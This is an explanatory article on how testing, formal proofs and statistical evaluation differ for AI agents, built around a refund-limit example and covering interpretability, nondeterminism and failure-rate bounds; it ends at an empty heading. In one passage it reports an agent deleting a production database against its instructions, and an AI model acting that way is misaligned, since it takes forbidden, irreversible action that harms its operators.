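# Testing and evaluating AI agents compared with verifying program code

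## How do testing a program, proving it correct and evaluating an agent differ?

Software testing, formal verification and agent evaluation are methods for finding out whether a computer system does what its owners need. Testing and formal verification were developed for conventional programs, which people write in a programming language and a computer executes exactly as written. Evaluation is the usual method for AI agents. An agent is a generative model, typically a large neural network that produces text, running in a loop where it calls other software ("tools"), receives the results and chooses its next action. Agents now write code, answer customers and move money, so it matters whether a good evaluation score justifies as much confidence as a passed test or a proof.

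For example, a shop might have a rule that it must never refund more than $100 on any one order. Its programmers can write the rule as a short function, or the shop can give the job of refunds to an agent that reads each customer's message and calls a payment tool. Either system might follow the rule for years, but they differ in what anyone can establish beforehand.

### The rule as a function

```
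refund(already_paid, request):      # whole cents, 64 bits, never negative
    if already_paid > 10000:            return 0
    if request > 10000 - already_paid:  return 0
    return request
```

The function takes the amount the shop has already refunded on the order and the amount the customer now wants. It returns the amount to pay, which is either the whole request or nothing.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Here, it says that for every pair of inputs, if the function returns a payment above zero, then that payment plus `already_paid` is at most 10,000 cents. This covers only overpayment, so a function that always returned 0 would satisfy the specification even though it would never pay a customer.

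A test runs the program once on a chosen input and checks the result. A programmer might call `refund(0, 15000)` and check that the answer is 0, then test the edge of the limit with `refund(6000, 4000)` and `refund(6000, 4001)`. The function is deterministic, meaning it gives the same output whenever the input and starting state are the same, so one run is enough to test each input until somebody changes the code.

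Passing a test on some inputs doesn't show that a program is correct on the others. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described the same obstacle in a much smaller device, a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. One multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but all 2^54 of them would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" This well-known remark is slightly too strong. Hillel Wayne's essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that a programmer can prove a function correct by running every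 input, provided the set of inputs is finite and, in practice, small. If the refund function accepted only whole dollars from 0 to 200, it would have 40,401 cases, which a laptop could run in a moment.

Tests of the full function can miss a real fault. Suppose the programmer had written the check in the more natural way, `if already_paid + request > 10000: return 0`. In a language such as C, unsigned 64-bit arithmetic starts again from zero after 2^64 − 1. If an order has $50 already refunded and the request is for 2^64 − 5,000 cents, the sum wraps round to 0, the check passes, and the function approves a payment of about $184 quadrillion. Only about one pair of inputs in 1.8 × 10^15 triggers the fault, so random testing would almost certainly miss it, as would any test that used a plausible amount. A similar case arose in the control software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. *The Future of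 Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper on software in medical devices, reports that formal analysis found five timing faults in that software before launch, and that the developers thought testing would have missed them.

Dijkstra's way out was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. Somebody who sees only inputs and outputs can do nothing except sample. Somebody who can see the internal structure can reason from it, and in a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra hoped that such reasoning might bring the number of necessary test cases down to zero. For the refund function as first written, the reasoning is short:

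- If `already_paid` is above 10,000, the function returns 0 and pays nothing.
- If `already_paid` is at most 10,000 and `request` is larger than what remains under the limit, the function again returns 0.
- In every other case `request` is at most 10,000 − `already_paid`. The function returns `request`, and adding `already_paid` gives a total of at most 10,000.

Each of the 2^128 pairs falls under one of these cases, so the specification holds for all of them, even though nobody has run the program on any. The subtraction is safe because the first line has already rejected anything above 10,000. For the faulty version, the same argument fails at a specific step, because a wrapped sum below 10,000 does not imply a true sum below 10,000. A person attempting the proof would find the fault without having to guess the input that triggers it.

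Formal verification uses software to check each step of such an argument, producing a proof that a program meets its specification for every input the proof covers. The proof still assumes that certain other components are correct, and these are called its trusted base. For the refund function, they include the proof checker, the compiler that translates the code, the processor, and the database that supplies `already_paid`. The database is the weak spot because two requests arriving at the same moment might both read a total of zero, and the shop would then pay $100 twice on one order even though each call met its specification.

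### The rule in the hands of an agent

In the agent version, the shop writes its rule in English as part of the instructions sent to the model with each customer's message. The model then calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary. The network combines these numbers with its weights, the numerical values learned in training, to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher score means a more likely continuation. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through an example with a three-word vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". To turn these scores into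 probabilities, the software raises the constant e to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and divides each result by their total of 11.22. The probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099.

The software then draws a token at random with those probabilities. About two runs in three continue with "cat" and about one in ten with "car". The software adds the token to the text and repeats the computation for the next position until the model produces a special token that ends the output, as *AdaSD* (2025) describes. Most systems let the operator make the draw more or less random, or always take the most likely token. When the draw is random, the process is stochastic, meaning that its outputs are drawn from a probability distribution and the same input can give different results.

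The model produces only text, and the loop around it turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model outputs either a message for the user or a request to call a tool. If it outputs a request, ordinary code executes the call, adds the result to the text, and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model outputs a message.

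Suppose a customer writes to the shop that a $140 jacket arrived torn. The model produces a request to look up the order, and the surrounding code adds the order details to the text. The model then produces a request to the payment tool, in which the amount is one or a few tokens, drawn like any others. If the probability is 0.998 for "100" and 0.001 for "140", the shop pays $140 in about one such run in a thousand. The instruction never to exceed $100 makes "100" much more likely, but it doesn't block other payments as the function's `if` does. To block them, the shop would have to put ordinary code between the model and the payment tool.

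Such instructions do fail in practice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. Long tasks make the problem worse. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that agents fixing software issues often take more than 40 steps, and that an early mistake can spoil later steps without any visible error until the end. If the refund agent misreads the order number at the start, its later steps may all be sensible but apply to the wrong order.

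### What an evaluation measures

A tester who sends the jacket message to the agent once and sees a $100 refund learns less than the same test would show about the function, because the agent may respond differently to the same message next time. Huo and colleagues compare this to what programmers call a flaky test, one that passes and then fails although nobody has changed the system. Testing the agent therefore requires sampling both the inputs and repeated runs on each input.

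Evaluation means running a model or agent many times and scoring the runs to estimate how often it behaves in a given way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the usual terms. A task is a situation with criteria for success, a trial is one attempt at it, and a grader, which software testers call a test oracle, decides whether the attempt succeeded. Graders can be people, programs or other models. In one of Anthropic's examples, a support agent handles a refund, and the graders check, among other things, that the agent verified the customer's identity, called the refund tool with an amount of at most 100, and showed empathy in its reply.

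That check on the amount would be too weak for the shop's rule, since two $60 refunds on one order would both pass. A better grader would ignore the individual calls and add up the order's refunds in the payment records after each trial. Anthropic similarly distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

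The shop wants to know the failure rate, which is the probability that a run under a stated set of conditions fails. If the testers write 200 customer messages, run each five times and find 3 overpayments in the 1,000 trials, they estimate a failure rate of 0.3 percent, with a margin of error that depends on the number of trials. The stated conditions are part of the result. They include the 200 messages, the version of the model, the wording of the instructions and the tools available, and if any of these changes, the 0.3 percent no longer describes the system the shop is running.

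An average success rate can also hide how failures are spread across tasks. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and compute a success rate p for each, then score the agent's consistency on that task as (2p − 1)^2. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents could each average 90 percent on ten tasks but differ in consistency. An agent that always fails one task and always completes the other nine scores 1, while an agent that fails every task one time in ten scores 0.64. The shop could use the first agent by keeping the one bad kind of request away from it, but the second could fail on any kind of request. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of new releases, although accuracy had risen a good deal.

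### Three kinds of claim

Panayotov (2026) writes in *Evals are not tests* that a test verifies an obligation and an evaluation estimates a tendency. His example of an obligation, that the system must refuse a payment above the limit, is very close to the shop's. The distinction is useful, but it overstates what a test shows. If the system refuses a $150 payment in a test, that verifies the obligation only for $150. Only a proof verifies it for every amount, so the comparison should include proofs as well as tests and evaluations.

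| Method | Form of the claim | Refund example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | This input gave the right result in this run | `refund(0, 15000)` returned 0 | Every other input |
| Evaluation | Under these sampled conditions, failures occur at about this rate | 3 overpayments in 1,000 trials | Which run fails next, and how the agent behaves under other conditions |
| Proof | For every input, the specification holds, given these assumptions | No pair of inputs makes the function take an order past $100 | Whether the assumptions are true and the specification is the right one |

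Collecting more of one kind of evidence does not produce another kind. A million more trials would make the shop's estimate of the failure rate much more precise, but it would still be an estimate of a rate. Panayotov makes this point about an agent that writes up discrepancies in financial records, where an analyst cannot tell from an average over 300 runs whether today's case is safe to close. A proof, in turn, does not provide a rate. If two simultaneous requests can make the assumption about `already_paid` false, the proof does not show whether that will happen twice a day or once a decade, so the shop would have to count.

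Evaluation can also address questions that proof cannot, because nobody can write a specification for them. The shop wants its agent to recognize from a rambling complaint that a jacket is torn, and to answer kindly, which many different replies could do. Huo and colleagues call correctness here distributional rather than point-valued, meaning that the tester checks whether behavior falls within an acceptable range instead of comparing it with a single expected answer.

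### What code permits and what programmers do

Most conventional software has never been proved correct, so proof is not what generally separates it from agents. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, describe mainstream engineering as a cycle of running code on concrete inputs and fixing what goes wrong, with specifications written in ambiguous prose or not at all. They believe this has left the world's computing infrastructure riddled with exploitable flaws. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, writes that formal methods are uncommon in industry, even among engineers of medical devices and aircraft.

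Most software is not proved correct, mainly because proof has cost more than the bugs it would prevent. Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system. As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of code, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. This is changing now that AI systems can write proofs. For example, *SWE-Proof* (2026) supplies formal specifications and machine-checked proofs for all 500 tasks in a standard benchmark of realistic programming problems.

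With enough effort, people have proved properties of programs far larger than a refund function. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) lists several cases, including the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software, where an analysis tool called Astrée proved that 132,000 lines of C contained no run-time errors. This property is narrower than full correctness, but it holds for every input the analysis covers.

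Most real shops would release the refund function with a dozen tests and no proof. Anyone who doubted it could still settle the question in a few minutes by reading its three lines, but nobody can do that with the model inside the agent. This difference applies only to the model, because the payment tool, the order database and the loop are conventional code. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps ordinary unit and integration tests for that outer layer and reserves probabilistic evaluation for the model.

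## Why can nobody read a model and know what it will do?

People usually give one of two reasons. One is opacity, meaning that the model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote or can follow. The other is randomness, meaning that the same message can lead to different replies. These are separate problems, though many explanations treat them as one. An engineer can remove the randomness without making the model any less opaque.

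A model that always gave the same answer to the same message would still not deserve roughly the trust people place in a compiler, because nobody can read its weights and know what it will do. Yet programmers often favor the second reason, that models are nondeterministic. In Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an engineer at that security firm argues that determinism is the fundamental distinction between a language model and a compiler.

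### Short code and billions of numbers

A basic program for running a language model is a few hundred lines long, and a good programmer can read it in an afternoon. The same program could run a model that handles refunds sensibly or one that pays whatever the customer demands, because the two models differ only in their weights.

Qwen3-32B, a freely downloadable model, has about 32 billion weights. Reading them at one per second without a break would take about a thousand years and would teach the reader very little about what the model will do.

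A model's length is a smaller obstacle to reading it than its lack of named parts with stated purposes. People can read programs of millions of lines because other people built them from such parts. In the refund function, the name `already_paid` tells the reader what the number means, and the first line's purpose is to reject orders over the limit. In a large program, a programmer who wants to know how the shop calculates tax can open the part called "tax" and ignore nearly everything else. A model has no such parts because training makes repeated small changes to all the weights, in whatever direction improves the model's output on the training examples. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) explains that researchers know exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs, but not why that arithmetic leads to the behavior they see.

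Anyone with the weights can find out what the model does with one message by running it. But nobody has a short, true statement about what it does with all messages, along with a reason to believe it. The refund function has such a statement ("the total never exceeds 10,000 cents"), and the argument for it has three cases. The statement "this model never requests more than $100" might also be true, but nobody knows an argument for it that is much shorter than trying every message.

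### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that seems to show that no such argument can exist. It concerns properties of a program's behavior, such as never paying more than $100, rather than properties of its text, such as containing an `if`. If some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

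The shop's case illustrates the proof. Suppose a company sold a checker that could read any refund program and always report correctly whether it ever overpays. To find out whether some other program, A, ever stops running on a given input, a customer could write a refund program that first runs A on that input and then pays $1,000, whatever the request. This refund program overpays if A stops and never pays anything if A runs forever, so the customer could tell from the checker's report whether A stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

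*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI models and adds a construction of its own. In it, a model contains a copy of the checker, runs it on the model's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker reported, so any verdict the checker gives on this model is wrong.

All of this concerns arbitrary programs, including ones designed to defeat the checker. People can still prove things about a particular program, as the three-case argument about the refund function shows. They can also build a checker that sometimes fails to reach an answer or raises a false alarm, which is how tools such as Astrée, the one that analyzed the Airbus code, get around the problem. Melo and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend building AI systems from parts that already have proofs, instead of trying to certify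 an arbitrary model afterwards. Fox (2024) goes further in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, arguing against earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether machines with traits such as "contained" or "moral" can be recognized.

The theorem also may not apply to neural networks. Rice's proof needs programs that can run forever, and one pass through a network always finishes after a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple steps. Melo and colleagues note that if the input is at most L bits long, somebody could in principle check all 2^L inputs. Questions about the network's behavior are therefore decidable, but there are far too many inputs to check in practice. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 possible messages of 1,000 tokens.

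Nobody could run the refund function on all of its 2^128 inputs, but the proof worked because the code sorts those inputs into three groups and treats each group in one simple way. So the number of inputs cannot be the whole obstacle either. A network also sorts its inputs into groups. In a simple kind of network, each neuron is either on or off, and for any one combination of on and off neurons, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. A person could try to check the formulas instead of the inputs, and researchers have proved some properties of small networks along these lines. But a large language model has over a million neurons, and even 300 of the simple kind allow up to 2^300 combinations, about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

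Even with unlimited computing power, the shop would still have no specification for qualities such as kindness. Melo and colleagues assume a "judge" function that decides whether each reply is right, and they accept that defining this function is the main practical difficulty.

An agent runs a model in a loop until the model outputs a final message, and nothing in the model guarantees that it ever will. If the agent can also store unlimited notes in files, or write and run programs, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Rice's theorem then applies again, so no algorithm can decide how an arbitrary agent of this kind will behave. Operators can make the system finite again by limiting the number of steps, as Melo and colleagues propose.

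Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this remedy covers only one fixed system at a time. If a system can rewrite itself, its owners would need a guarantee for every finite configuration it might turn into. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can confirm all the statements that hold in every finite structure. This is a fair objection to certifying a self-modifying system permanently, but it has little force against the shop's agent, which has fixed weights and could easily be limited to 50 steps. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed finite system is decidable, though in the worst case it would take impossibly long to compute. The shop would still lose any guarantee whenever it replaced the model, but the same happens when programmers change ordinary code.

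So a proof about one particular agent may be mathematically possible, but the shop doesn't have one because nobody understands the network well enough to write it.

### How much researchers can read

Interpretability researchers try to supply this understanding by working out what the parts of a trained network do, and much of their work concerns neurons. In a language model, a neuron computes a number, its activation, from the model's internal representation of the text. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by this activation and adds the result to the representation, where later neurons can use it.

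Until recently, most researchers thought that studying neurons one by one was hopeless. A 2023 OpenAI project found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that network instead.

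*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata started the OpenAI project and works at the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay treats each neuron as having two "poles", because a neuron can do one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Many neurons that seem to detect a jumble of things turn out to have developed in small steps. One detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 percent figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

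Other groups have reached compatible results by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can trace a computation through about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. For example, one neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the Gospels, and adds the name "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

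Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and others, then tested whether descriptions of neurons are good enough to make predictions (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron studied, then gave it to another model. Using only the description, that model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The team also removed neurons, and substituting activations guessed from their descriptions repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.

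These are large advances on 1.7 percent. If they hold up, the weights are not the meaningless tangle that many people took them for.

### From neurons to behavior

A description of what a neuron does is not enough to predict how the model will handle refunds. Every programmer knows what `+` and `>` do, and the line `if already_paid + request > 10000` in the faulty refund function contains nothing harder. The fault was in how those operations combined on inputs that nobody had thought about. Someone who understood every neuron in the shop's model would face the same problem with far more operations.

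inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a study by a pseudonymous group, counted how many. Tigges and colleagues had found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in one model and raise its loss by only 2.9 percent. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the text that actually comes next.) The study applied the same allowance of 2.9 percent to 23 open models and asked how many neurons each one had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the largest has many more neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to go through the computation behind a single token. Software could do it faster, but the result would explain one token of one reply to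 one message, and so would have the same scope as a test.

The 2.9 percent increase in loss also hides the errors the shop cares about. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the earlier example, the model gives "100" a probability of 0.998 and "140" a probability of 0.001. If a simplified version of the model raised "140" to 0.01 and lowered "100" to 0.989, the shop would overpay ten times as often, but the loss on that token would rise only from 0.002 to 0.011. For a model with an average loss of 2, a 2.9 percent increase is 0.058, so the simplified model could be much more dangerous and still pass as nearly equivalent.

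Parts can also combine in unexpected ways. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's internal state to change its behavior. One vector steered a model toward four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was applied. Two other vectors each steered toward one task, but together they steered toward an unrelated one. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, the experiment doesn't show how often such effects arise on their own. It does show that someone who correctly understands each part separately can still be wrong about what the parts do together.

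Researchers can already use neurons for monitoring and investigation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. These worked better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in modified models. The shop could monitor a neuron that fires when a customer is trying to manipulate the agent, and send those conversations to an employee.

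The field began with a more ambitious aim. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes the early hope that reading a network would let people anticipate harmful behavior before anyone had seen it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term project of fully understanding networks toward work that should help safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change more to urgency than to failure, since models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down and the team soon wants tools that can inspect their internals.

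### Where the randomness comes from

The randomness is much easier to explain. Most of it is deliberate, and operators control it with a setting called temperature. The network gives each possible next token i a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / (e^(z_1 / T) + e^(z_2 / T) + … + e^(z_n / T))

Here T is the temperature and n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The example in the previous section used T = 1. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores, and a higher one narrows them.

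Suppose the refund agent has reached the amount in a payment request, and only three tokens matter: "100" with a score of 6, "140" with a score of 3 and "50" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the software divides the scores by 0.5, which gives 12, 6 and 2. Raising e to these powers gives about 162,755, 403 and 7, which total about 163,166. The probability of "140" is therefore 403 / 163,166, or about 0.25 percent.

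| Temperature | "100" | "140" | "50" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.6% | 17.1% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 94.6% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.25% | 0.005% |

Lowering the temperature T from 1 to 0.5 makes this overpayment about 19 times rarer. It remains possible at any T above zero, because e raised to any power is positive. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the token with the highest score every time. This should make the model deterministic.

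Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment with a large Qwen model. The researchers set the temperature to zero and sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

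The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals.

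The order of the additions changes from one run to the next because a server handles requests from many users in one batch, and its software divides up long additions to suit the size of that batch. When the server is busy, the batch is larger, the additions happen in a different order, and rounding makes the scores come out very slightly different. Many engineers blamed graphics processors, which perform thousands of operations at once and may finish them in a different order each time. But when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a processor, the results were identical to the last bit.

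A tiny change in rounding usually doesn't affect which word the model picks, because the highest score stays the highest, but it can when two words are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Rounding can reverse their order, and everything after that word may then differ, because the model continues from its own earlier output. This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, since the changed word may be the name of a tool.

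The solution is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, built a deterministic mode on the same idea. A model can therefore be made repeatable, at least until the hardware, the software or the weights change.

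### Would a repeatable model be enough?

Suppose the shop accepts this trade-off, sets the temperature to zero, uses the deterministic software and fixes the model version. Its agent is now a mathematical function, so one run on the torn-jacket message shows what the agent will always do with that message, as long as the order records are the same.

A repeatable result for one message doesn't tell the shop how the agent will handle the next. If a customer writes "coat" instead of "jacket", the input is different, and nobody can tell without running it whether "140" will now score higher than "100". Joshi and colleagues found that models which looked perfectly reliable on a standard wording failed a substantial part of the time when the experimenters paraphrased the instructions, reordered them or added noise. The refund function is different because the argument that it is correct covers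 every request. Repeatability can even make matters worse. If "140" has the highest score for some message, an agent at temperature zero will overpay on it every time, and any customer who discovers the wording can use it again.

The engineer at Trail of Bits gives a good example of a repeatable mistake, though for a different purpose. The engineer asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a tiny C function, which adds 1 to a number, into Python. All three produced the same code, which failed to preserve the C function's behavior in one case. When the number is already the largest its type can hold, the behavior is undefined in C, but Python produces a larger number. Randomness played no part in this. The essay's better point is that compilers preserve a program's meaning because people designed them to, not because they are deterministic. A compiler that dropped every tenth line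 would also be deterministic, but it would not preserve the program's meaning.

Software normally draws its "random" numbers from a formula that starts from a number called a seed. With the deterministic software and a fixed seed, the agent repeats itself exactly, even at a temperature of 1. The shop could then replay the agent's behavior but would otherwise know no more about it than before.

Computer scientists have proved a great deal about programs that use randomness, so randomness is not the obstacle to proof. A standard example is the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime, as software must do when it creates certain cryptographic keys. To test an odd number n, the program first writes n − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd. It then picks a random number a below n, called the base, and calculates the remainder of a^d on division by n. The number n passes this round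 of the test if the remainder is 1 or n − 1, or if repeatedly squaring it, up to s − 1 times, and taking the remainder on division by n each time, produces n − 1.

A prime number passes with any base, but a composite number, one with smaller factors, can also pass by luck. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. Here n − 1 is 2 × 45, so s is 1 and d is 45. With a base of 2 the remainder is 57, which shows that 91 is composite, but with a base of 10 the remainder is 90 and the number passes. It passes with 18 of the 90 possible bases. Mathematicians have proved that any odd composite number above 9 passes with at most a quarter of the possible bases. If the program runs k rounds and draws each base independently, a composite number therefore passes all of them with a probability of at most 4^−k. After 20 rounds that is less than one in a trillion.

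This guarantee about a random program holds for every composite number n, including one that an attacker picked to cause trouble, because the attacker can't choose the bases. The shop can't get the same kind of guarantee by running its agent 20 times on each message and comparing the answers. Nobody has proved that, for every message, the agent errs on at most a quarter of its runs. On some messages it may err nearly always, and then 20 runs would agree on the wrong amount.

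Opacity and randomness therefore vary independently, and all four combinations exist:

| | Deterministic | Random |
|---|---|---|
| People have a proof about every input | The refund function | The Miller–Rabin test |
| Nobody has such a proof | A model at temperature zero on deterministic software | The same model with random draws |

Randomness affects how people should test a model. Joshi and colleagues argue against forcing a model to give one repeatable output and judging it by that output, because a language model is a probability distribution over replies and the single most likely reply shows little of that distribution. In their experiments, tests with one deterministic output underestimated the risk of rare harmful replies, which appeared only when they drew many samples and varied the wording. These tests also missed abilities that appeared when a model could try several lines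 of reasoning.

If the shop's agent would overpay a refund about once in a thousand random draws, a tester who sets the temperature to zero will still see a correct refund every time, even in a million runs. The test will therefore miss the overpayments that customers receive if the shop runs the agent at a temperature of 1.

But the paper's slogan, that deterministic inference "kills", is too strong. It conflates always taking the most likely token with making the arithmetic repeatable, and an operator can do either without the other. The method from Thinking Machines Lab only makes the arithmetic repeatable. A tester can use it at any temperature and draw a thousand samples from a thousand different seeds to get an estimate of the whole distribution that others can reproduce exactly. When one of those runs ends in an overpayment, a programmer can replay it token by token to see where it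 went wrong, which is hard to do with a failure that may not happen again.

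## How much does a run of successful trials show?

Suppose the shop sends its refund agent 1,000 customer messages, picked at random from those it receives, and sees no overpayment. The agent's failure rate might be zero, but it might also be one in 5,000, since an agent with that rate gets through 1,000 trials without a failure about 82 percent of the time. This result can't distinguish between the two rates, but testers can use it to calculate which higher rates are implausible.

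### The bound from trials without a failure

If the failure rate is p, each trial succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the trials are also independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of another, all n of them succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability shrinks as p grows. Testers usually dismiss any p that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time, so the highest value they keep is the solution of

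(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 29,500 |
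| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | about 1 |

An agent that has succeeded in a thousand trials in a row could still overpay 3,000 customers a day if it handled a million requests daily. To show that it overpays on fewer than one in a million requests, the shop would need about 3 million trials without a failure. At 10 cents a trial, this would cost $300,000, and the grader would have to be at least as reliable as the agent.

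Testers state these bounds "with 95 percent confidence", which means that people who always use this method will set the bound too low at most one time in 20. The 95 percent is not the probability that this particular agent's rate is below the bound. That probability also depends on what the shop had reason to believe before the test.

If some trials fail, a similar calculation gives a range for the true failure rate. For 3 overpayments in 1,000 independent trials, the 95 percent range runs from about 0.06 to 0.87 percent, so the true rate could be nearly three times the measured 0.3 percent.

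### Why five runs of one message are not five messages

The evaluation in the first section ran each of 200 messages five times, so its 1,000 runs were not independent trials. Even if it had found no overpayments, the bound of 0.30 percent would require the agent to be equally likely to fail on every message. At the other extreme, the agent always overpays on certain messages and never on the rest. Repeat runs of a message then add no information, so the shop effectively has 200 trials and the bound is 1.5 percent. The shop doesn't know which kind of agent it has, so it can safely state only the 1.5 percent bound. In the same way, one randomly picked message run 1,000 times would support a bound of only 95 percent.

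Both kinds of variation enter the standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. Let B be the variance of success rates between tasks, and let W be the average variance between runs of the same task. If the testers run m tasks r times each, then

(standard error)^2 = B / m + W / (m × r)

More runs per task shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both.

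The two agents from the first section both average 90 percent. One fails each task one time in ten, so B is 0 and W is 0.09. The other always fails the same tenth of the tasks, so B is 0.09 and W is 0. With 200 tasks and five runs of each, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points for the first agent and 2.1 for the second. Running each task a thousand times would reduce the first agent's standard error almost to zero but leave the second's unchanged.

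The shop can find out which case it is in by checking which messages led to the failures. If the 3 overpayments came from three different messages, the standard error of the 0.3 percent is about 0.17 percentage points, the same as for independent trials. If all 3 came from one message, it is about 0.30 percentage points. In that case, the programmers can also study what is odd about that message, which failed in three of its five runs.

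### pass@k and pass^k

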